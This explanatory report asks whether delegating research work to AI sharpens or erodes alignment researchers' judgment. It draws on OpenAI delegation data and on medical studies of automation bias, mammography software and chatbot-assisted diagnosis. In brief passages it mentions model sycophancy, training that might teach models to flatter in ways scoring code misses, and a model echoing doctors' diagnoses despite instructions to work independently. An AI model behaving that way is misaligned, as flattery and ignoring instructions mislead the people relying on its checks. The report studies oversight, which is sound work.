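# Does AI Assistance Sharpen or Erode the Judgment of Alignment Researchers?

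## The question and how it can be measured

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and check whether the systems do. They now hand much of their daily work to language models, the same kind of system they study. A model may write the code for an experiment, run it, summarise the results and draft the conclusion. Researchers get more done this way, but it is less clear whether they also get better at telling good research from bad. A model can catch mistakes a researcher missed, but a researcher who always has a model at hand may check less carefully and, in time, get worse at checking.

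*Judgment* here means the ability to tell sound work from flawed work, measured by how often a person's verdicts are right. Much of what is known about how computer aids affect judgment comes from medicine, because doctors have used them for much longer than alignment researchers have.

### What alignment researchers do, and what they hand over

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method makes a model less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The team has to choose the comparison and the test questions, write the code that trains two versions of the model and scores their answers, and monitor the runs for crashes. It then reads a sample of the answers to see whether the scores track flattery or something else, such as length. Finally, it decides what the evidence shows. The method may work in general, or only on questions like those in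 the test, or it may have taught the model to flatter in ways the scoring code does not detect.

Models now do a large share of the middle of this process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks the tasks its researchers delegate to agents, meaning models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves. In October, agents finished without human help an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Performance varies a great deal with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference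 (running a finished model).

Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the rise may come from choosing tasks more skillfully rather than from better models. Whatever the cause, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 45 hours, per OpenAI researcher per day. Runtime measures activity, and much of it leaves nothing to read, but it seems unlikely that anyone reads all the output line by line.

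People still mostly handle the beginning and end of the research process. Two months before the November report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sorted the output of the company's agents into six phases of research work: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had also grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. People set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. They also steered the agents during tasks, intervening at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months. Staff whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches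 a similar view from outside the company, though its results are tentative.

OpenAI's numbers cover its whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so they are only a rough guide to what alignment researchers do. They do suggest a difficulty, which is that researchers increasingly decide what an experiment shows by relying on code that an AI wrote and ran.

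A success rate of 46% also differs from the chance that a finished result is correct, because many failed tasks end in a crash or an error message. Those failures take little judgment to notice. Researchers need judgment to catch failures that look like successes, such as a scoring script that runs without errors but counts refusals as honest answers.

### Three questions with separate answers

"Does AI assistance improve judgment?" runs together three questions.

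- Is *assisted performance* better, meaning that people reach the right verdict more often with the AI available than without it?
- Is *unaided performance* worse later, meaning that the same people do less well than before once the AI is gone?
- Do people catch the model's own errors?

Different ways of measuring judgment can produce very different results, as an invented example shows. A researcher reviews 100 experimental results with help from a model that is wrong about ten of them. Working alone, she would judge 70 correctly, including seven of those ten. With the model, she judges 80 correctly, but only two of those ten. The model raises her overall accuracy by ten percentage points but makes her much worse at catching its mistakes. None of these numbers measures how well she would do without the model a year from now.

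Each question therefore needs its own kind of study. To measure assisted performance, experimenters can randomly choose which people or cases get AI assistance. To measure unaided performance, they have to test people without the AI after a period of use and compare the results with an earlier baseline, as a Polish study of colonoscopy did. To measure how people handle the model's errors, they need to analyze the cases where the model was wrong separately, or insert deliberate mistakes, called *planted errors*, and measure the share people catch. A good result on one measure does not replace the others. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review of human-factors research, argues that a system that improves lesion detection but weakens doctors' unaided vigilance cannot be considered a success based on detection alone.

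Researchers in this area use a handful of terms, and most of them belong to one of the three questions.

The best outcome for assisted performance is *complementarity*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In alignment work, a researcher might notice that a test question gives away its own answer while the model finds a bug in the scoring code, so their joint review catches both faults. Teams often fall short of this. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment on skin-cancer predictions in which the AI was right in 12 of 15 cases, or 80%. People who saw its predictions were right 67% of the time, which was better than they had done alone but worse than the AI.

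One way to fall short is *under-reliance*, which means answering wrongly even though the AI's advice was right. For example, a researcher might dismiss an AI's correct warning that two training runs used different data, and report the difference between the runs as a finding. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of clinical consultations, found something similar among physicians. Their chats with an AI assistant contained many sound recommendations that they left out of their answers. If they had adopted every recommendation the assistant made, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant.

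*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output with too little checking, so that its errors become the person's errors. For example, a researcher who relies on a model's summary of 500 transcripts without opening any of them repeats the summary's errors in the paper. *Over-reliance* is a related but more exact term for doing worse with assistance than without it on the cases where the AI is wrong. For example, a reviewer passes a mislabelled graph they would have spotted alone because an AI-generated review rated the paper as sound. Unlike automation bias, which is a way of working, over-reliance is a result, so establishing it requires knowing how people would have done on the same cases unaided. The skin-cancer experiment included that comparison and found that performance fell below the unaided level on every case where the AI was wrong and rose above it on every case where the AI was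 right.

Checking is harder to measure in ordinary work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for greater expertise. This pattern is encouraging, though the messages don't show any checking the scientists did outside the chat.

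The last two terms concern what happens to people over time. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person once had. An experienced researcher who has let a model read transcripts for a year may no longer notice, when reading them alone, that a system is behaving well only because it is being tested. *Failure to acquire skill* happens to learners who never form the skill because the AI did the work they would have practised on. A doctoral student whose model debugs every experiment may never learn what a broken experiment looks like. Deskilling can be measured by comparing a person's performance without the AI to their own earlier level. Learners have no earlier level, so they have to be compared with other learners who practised without the AI.

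### The break-even point

Whether assistance helps on average depends on how often the AI is right and on how strongly people respond to it in each case. Suppose the AI is right with probability *q*. When it is right, it improves a person's performance by *g* (the gain), and when it is wrong, it worsens performance by *h* (the harm). The net effect is

*qg* − (1 − *q*)*h*.

At the break-even point the gains and harms cancel, so *qg* = (1 − *q*)*h*. Solving for *q* gives

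*q* = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the AI has to be right more than half the time to do more good than harm. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the AI has to be right more than two thirds of the time.

An experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses provides numbers for *g* and *h*. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient on a numerical scale. Good performance meant high concern for real emergencies and low concern for the rest. Participants worked under four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would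 need emergency care, AI annotations on the patient's data, and both prediction and annotations.

The three researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most correct predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies on their own. A fall of 100% means that their ratings no longer distinguished the two, and a larger fall means that they had them backwards. Annotations beside the prediction made little difference. Rayo described the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, as an "indicator that swept everything else away" in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

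At the midpoints of the ranges, *g* is 60 and *h* is 108, so the break-even point is 108 / 168, or about 64%. Across the full ranges, it runs from 59% to 69%. On these figures, an AI that was right 60% of the time would probably leave the nurses worse off.

This is only a rough illustration. The figures come from the best and worst predictions, and most predictions in use fall between them. The formula also treats each prediction as either right or wrong, which does not quite fit these predictions because they were percentages and could be somewhat misleading. Nearly all the participants were students.

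Other studies give quite different ratios. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations significantly reduced junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations. If *g* is close to zero, the break-even point is close to 100%, and an AI would have to be right almost every time to avoid doing net harm. By contrast, in an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds, correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, though wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy there too. No single break-even figure applies across tasks.

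The Kücking result is among those that Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, draws on for a simulation of how people use AI advice. One version of the model helps to explain where *g* and *h* come from. A person follows the AI with probability *R* and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is right with probability *p*. The expected error rate with an AI of accuracy *q* is then

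*R*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*).

Without the AI, the error rate is 1 − *p*. Assistance changes that rate by *R*(*p* − *q*), so it lowers the error rate exactly when the AI is more accurate than the person. How readily the person follows advice, *R*, changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

That holds for someone who follows good and bad advice equally often, but a person who can tell them apart does better. A researcher who is right 70% of the time alone and follows the AI 80% of the time whatever it recommends breaks even when the AI is 70% accurate. If she follows correct advice 80% of the time but wrong advice only 40% of the time, *g* is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, *h* is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the break-even point falls to about 54%. Catching the model's errors is thus part of what makes assistance worth having. Morey, Rayo and Woods concluded that the nurses did not reliably recognise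 when a prediction was right or wrong, and they did not attribute this to lack of effort. The algorithm also did poorly on cases that nurses found easy on their own, so its mistakes fell where the nurses had the most accuracy to lose.

### Better models and rarer errors

As models improve, *q* rises, which reduces the average harm (1 − *q*)*h* if *h* stays the same. But *h* may also rise, because people rely more on a system they believe is accurate. Tajima cites experiments by Yin and colleagues in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. They agreed with the model about 75% of the time when told its accuracy was 60%, and about 82% of the time when told it was 95%.

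If these rates applied equally to wrong answers, people would accept 30 of the 40 errors the 60% model makes in 100 cases, and about four of the five the 95% model makes. The number of accepted errors would fall by a factor of about seven. But each remaining error would be more likely to get through, since people would reject fewer than a fifth of the stronger model's errors, compared with a quarter of the weaker model's.

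There are further reasons to expect this, though they rest more on argument than measurement. A reviewer who checks everything finds errors in 40 of every 100 outputs when the model is right 60% of the time, but in only one of every 100 when it is right 99% of the time. Each check takes the same work but is rarely rewarded with a find, and the reviewer sees fewer examples of what a mistake looks like. Developers also tend to fix obvious faults first, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be subtle.

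Some errors also do more harm than others. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Errors are relatively easy to catch in mathematics because others can check each step of a proof. An undetected error in alignment research can spread from one result to the next in the same way, and the UK AI Security Institute raises this concern about safety assessments built from AI-written research. An average over all cases would barely reflect such an error.

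Rare errors are also hard to study. To see how a reviewer handles 20 natural mistakes, an experimenter needs about 50 outputs from a model that is right 60% of the time, but about 2,000 from one that is right 99% of the time. The experimenter can plant mistakes instead, provided that they resemble the ones the model would make on its own.

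## Mammogram readers with computer prompts

Cancers are about as rare in breast screening as errors are from a very accurate model. Radiologists in the Swedish screening programme find about five in every 1,000 women. Because cancers are so rare, researchers collect mammograms (breast X-rays) whose outcome they know from biopsies or years of follow-up, and include a much higher share of cancers than a clinic would see. They then count the cancers that readers miss with and without a computer's help.

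### Missing marks and false marks

A mammogram reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. *Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software analyses the same image and marks areas that look suspicious, such as masses or small calcium deposits. The marks prompt the reader to look again at spots they may have passed over, but the reader still makes the decision. CAD helps most when people and software miss different cancers, because if both miss the same ones, the marks mostly fall where the reader would have looked anyway.

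The software can mislead the reader in two ways. A missing mark may falsely reassure the reader that an image is clear. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees no marks on a mammogram, signs it off quickly and misses a small tumour. A false mark on healthy tissue may lead the reader to recall a healthy woman or draw attention away from a cancer elsewhere in the image.

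In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues measured the effects of both errors on ten readers from Britain's NHS screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI system, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it wrongly marked.

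On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median *sensitivity*, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, a clear case of over-reliance. But readers did better with the AI on the cases it wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers found suspicious when working alone. The AI put three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers then found it suspicious. The low scores may have reassured them, though the experiment did not test this.

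The eye-tracking data may partly explain the missed cancers. Readers' eyes came to rest on points in the image slightly less often when the AI had missed the cancer, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) interprets this as reduced search effort. But the change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

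The AI was wrong on nearly half of the test cases, far more often than in a clinic. Every reader did the unaided round first, and the readers had little experience with such software. A laboratory study with a more ordinary mix of cases had more favourable results. According to the Radiological Society of North America, 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women were more accurate overall with AI support and spent more time looking at actual tumours, but their average sensitivity did not clearly change.

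### Why the strongest readers lost the most

An average can hide large differences between readers. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a British experiment with an older CAD product. Fifty professional readers had each examined 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with the software's marks and once without, in random order. The original researchers found no significant effect on average, and no evidence that the software affected able and less able readers differently.

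Povyakalo and colleagues looked for gains and losses that might have cancelled out. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the fraction of readers who missed it unaided. They scored each reader's ability as

*ability* = *sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1,

where *specificity* is the share of cancer-free cases the reader correctly clears. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. These readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without marks. The difference between the two probabilities was their estimate of the software's effect.

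The estimates suggested a dividing line at an ability of 0.65, with six readers above it and 44 below. With the computer's marks, the 44 weaker readers gained 1.6 percentage points of sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six strongest readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 difficult cancers, those that at least half of all readers had missed unaided (interval 3.4 to 25.7).

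The results without assistance help to explain why one tool could do both.

| Share of cancers found | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers, unaided | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| 6 strongest readers, unaided | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Software alone | 82.2% | 26.7% |

The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers, so its marks could help a weaker reader find some they had overlooked. It correctly marked only four of the 15 difficult ones, so a reader who took a missing mark as reassurance would be misled most often on those. This would affect the strongest readers most, because they would have found more of the difficult cancers alone. With the software, their detection rate for these cancers fell 14.5 points to about 26%, almost exactly the software's own rate and slightly below that of the weaker readers working alone.

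The gains were small but spread over many more decisions than the losses. The weaker readers' detection rate on easier cancers rose by 1.6 points, which comes to about 32 more cancers caught over roughly 1,980 decisions. The strongest readers' loss comes to 13 fewer over only about 90 decisions. A clinic that sent its hardest cases to its best readers could see a much worse overall result.

This evidence is only suggestive. Povyakalo and colleagues described their analysis as exploratory, and they drew the dividing lines after seeing the results. They also selected the strongest readers partly on the same unaided readings that served as the baseline. Some of those readers probably had a lucky session, so their scores would tend to fall the next time regardless of the software. The researchers thought this effect was small, because readers' ability scores were only weakly related to how many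 cancers they found.

They also did not confirm that missing marks caused the loss. When they separated the cancers the software had marked correctly from those it had not, neither group showed a significant effect. Two supplementary studies by the same team support that explanation better. In those studies, the software had failed to mark many of the cancers correctly, and radiologists caught significantly fewer cancers with it than without it. The newer NHS experiment, which made a direct comparison on unmarked cancers, points to the same cause.

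### How far expertise protects

CAD marks direct a reader to a place in the image to inspect. Some systems instead give an assessment of the mammogram. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond when such assessments are wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising breast findings, and saw a suggested rating for each from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

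| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The three groups scored within three points of each other when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more often than right.

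Expertise therefore gave partial protection at best. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, which makes it harder to tell how much the false ratings reduced each group's accuracy. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the problem may have more to do with how people take advice than with AI.

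The most experienced radiologists did best with false advice here, while the most skilled readers in the reanalysis lost the most. These results are compatible because the reanalysis compared each group with its own unaided performance, whereas Dratsch and colleagues compared groups with each other. Suppose an expert would rate 80% of the misleading cases correctly alone and a novice 45%. If false advice lowers the expert to 45% and the novice to 20%, the expert still does better but has lost 35 percentage points, compared with the novice's 25.

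The kind of error the computer makes also seems to matter. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans, some with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. The experienced NHS readers also coped well with false marks but missed many cancers that had no mark.

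One plausible explanation is that an expert can examine a marked spot and reject the mark, but has nothing to reject when the computer fails to mark a spot. A false rating of a whole image falls between the two, since the reader can see the rating but cannot check it by inspecting one spot. No single experiment has compared all three kinds of error across levels of expertise, and most of these groups were very small.

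In *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, Requarth (2026) draws a lesson for scientists from the loss among the six strongest readers. Requarth argues that an expert may be good at rejecting bad suggestions without noticing that the AI has changed which problems seem worth thinking about. This would resemble the effect of a missing mark, but no one has yet followed scientists using AI in their own field to see whether it happens.

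### The MASAI trial

AI did not make screening worse in the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, despite what the laboratory results might lead one to expect. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's X-ray, a computer randomly assigned her to standard or AI-supported screening.

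*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, compares two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. In the other group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists viewed the images without marks first. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

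Radiologists found cancer far more often in women with the highest score. In an analysis of the first 80,000 participants, 2,875 women in the AI group had a score of 10, and radiologists found cancer in 208 of them, or one in 14. They found only six cancers among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. The remaining 30 cancers in this breakdown were among the 6,351 women who scored 8 or 9.

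Most women in the AI group needed only one reading, so the group required 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. Radiologists still found more cancers in the AI group, 244 compared with 203, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. It became significant in the full trial, for which Sánchez gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, an increase of 29%. In the earlier analysis, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

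Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The early analysis gave some reason for concern, since radiologists found 60 *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, in the AI group and 38 in the standard group. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. If AI support caused radiologists to miss dangerous cancers, many of them should appear as interval cancers.

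Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), had defined success as a rate no more than 20% above the standard group's. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly succeeded. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasises the 12% reduction in interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

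Sensitivity, meaning cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Since the interval rate changed little, most of the improvement in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these additional cancers may have been harmless, but sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for *in situ* ones, so harmless cancers are less likely to be the main explanation. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

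### How screening can improve despite biased readers

MASAI does not contradict the laboratory experiments, partly because it used AI differently. The older software added marks to mammograms that a radiologist was already reading, whereas MASAI used risk scores to decide which mammograms warranted a second radiologist. Cancer was so rare among women with low scores that a second reading would have found very little, and a reader who relaxed somewhat could miss only a few cancers.

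Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence the radiologists and hoped to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A low score was meant to make a reader less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make the reader look harder. But the radiologists did not follow the scores automatically. They recalled 189 of the 490 women the AI placed in its highest-risk group, and 136 of those 189 had cancer.

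AI marks appear to help radiologists detect more cancers even when AI doesn't change who reads which mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes a prospective study from South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. With AI marks, cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls.

The AI's accuracy also matters. Suppose readers' sensitivity falls by 32 points on cancers the AI fails to mark, as it did in the NHS experiment. The AI in that experiment missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so its marks on the other 26 would have to raise sensitivity by about 17 points to make up for the loss. If the AI misses only one cancer in ten, a rise of less than four points is enough. Readers with the same bias can therefore do worse with AI in a laboratory test where it misses many cancers, but better with it in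 a clinic where it misses few.

Earlier studies of the AI version used in MASAI suggest it was accurate enough for this. It gave its highest score to 87–90% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. So, like the older software, it was weaker on the cancers that people also tended to miss.

MASAI also measured the performance of the whole system rather than the effect on any one reader. It did not compare how a radiologist read a cancer the AI had missed with how the same radiologist read it unaided. Some readers may have missed cancers because the AI had not marked them, while better detection elsewhere more than made up for those misses. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms had not changed. That rate can reveal harm from false marks but not from missing ones. The later count of interval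 cancers is a better test, though it could not detect just a few additional misses.

One clinic's results also may not hold elsewhere. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and Lång and colleagues warned that over-reliance might grow if people came to see the AI as safe. A much larger trial is under way in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years.

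MASAI provides only weak evidence on whether working with AI weakens unaided reading. The same radiologists read for both groups, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for. If their unaided reading had deteriorated, cancer detection in the standard group should have fallen, which would have made the AI look better by comparison. Detection in that group was 5.0 per 1,000 women over the whole trial, about the same as in the screening programme beforehand.

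## Doctors consulting a chatbot

Breast-screening software shows a radiologist its marks or scores whether or not she wants them. A chatbot gives advice when a doctor asks for it, in fluent prose and usually with reasons. The doctor chooses what to ask, how much of the answer to read and what to do with it. She can therefore make mistakes by failing to use good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

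### Good advice left unused

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, giving points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

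GPT-4 scored 92% working alone, but some of the doctors may never have seen an answer that good, so the trial could not show that they ignored better advice. When GPT-4 worked alone, it received the full case and a prompt that the researchers had refined. The doctors had no training in how to prompt it, and eight of the 50 had never used a chatbot before.

The trial took place in late 2023 and is best treated as out of date. In most later trials, doctors did better with AI than without it. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI-written second opinions, cites a 2025 trial by Goh's team in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks, though they took longer. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a far larger benefit among 58 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using language models. Those with access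 to a model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The course may have contributed, but every doctor took it, so the trial cannot show how much. These doctors also had more room to improve than the Americans, who scored 74% without AI.

Another approach is to make sure doctors see the model's full analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, wrote a long prompt that turned GPT-4 into a diagnostic partner. The doctor pasted in the whole case, and the model gave its own ranked diagnoses and next steps. It could then compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on where the two differed. Seventy American doctors tried the system on the same six cases that Goh's team used, and both versions of it raised their scores.

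| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Trial in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

Everett and colleagues credit the design of the system, because GPT-4 alone did about as well in their trial as in the earlier one. But more of their doctors were also regular users of generative AI, with 27 of the 70 using it at least weekly, compared with eight of the 50 a year earlier.

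In all three trials, the doctors with AI scored below the AI alone, although the gap in the third was small enough to be due to chance. Doctors relying too little on the AI, as they did in *First, do NOHARM*, may explain part of such gaps. The 101 doctors in that study each handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Those who used the AI averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and longer chats were not associated with better answers.

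The form of the advice can also matter. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, neither a model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved doctors' accuracy compared with no AI.

### When a team beats its better member

Outside medicine too, people working with an AI often perform worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people, an AI and the two together performed on the same task. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

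Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The team outperformed both partners when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, who tested different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People who classified photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

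If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95% of the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19). These figures are rough upper limits on the accuracy each group could have reached by choosing between the two answers. The people classifying birds came close to their limit, while those judging reviews stayed far below theirs. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

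The kind of task also mattered. Teams showed a loss when they chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and tended to show a gain when they created something, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. Judging whether work is sound is closer to choosing among fixed options.

The search ended in June 2023, so few of these experiments can have involved modern chatbots. Models have since overtaken people on many more tasks, and on those tasks teams would now tend to do worse than the AI alone. That matters if using the AI alone is a real option. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing the team with the unaided person remains useful where safety rules out full automation, or where an AI does not align with human values. This applies to people whose job is to check an AI.

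The experiments may also understate what people can learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only ten of the 74 gave participants the right answer after each trial. Without that feedback, people have little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

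Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Teams that received explanations without feedback did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31), while those that received both tended to do better than either partner alone (*g* = 0.30), though the second estimate rests on 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the difference might come from other features of the studies that provided it.

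### Seeing the advice first or second

A doctor can consult the chatbot before or after forming her own opinion. Seeing the advice first risks *anchoring*, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgment towards it. Forming an opinion first should protect against this, and it also leaves a record of what the doctor thought without help.

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 to answer first, show the AI their answer and then revise it. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who answered first. After adjustment, the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher (interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

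These results do not rule out harm from anchoring. GPT-4 was considerably better than the doctors at these cases, so anchoring on its answers would tend to raise their scores. Forming an opinion first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the AI mostly handled the six cases well, so the average score is a poor test of that benefit. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

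When doctors answered first, the AI unexpectedly anchored on their opinions. In the 58 cases the researchers sampled, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when it had not seen the doctor's view. That rose to 48% when it had, even though it was instructed to work independently. A doctor who receives such a list may take it as confirmation, when part of it repeats her own opinion.

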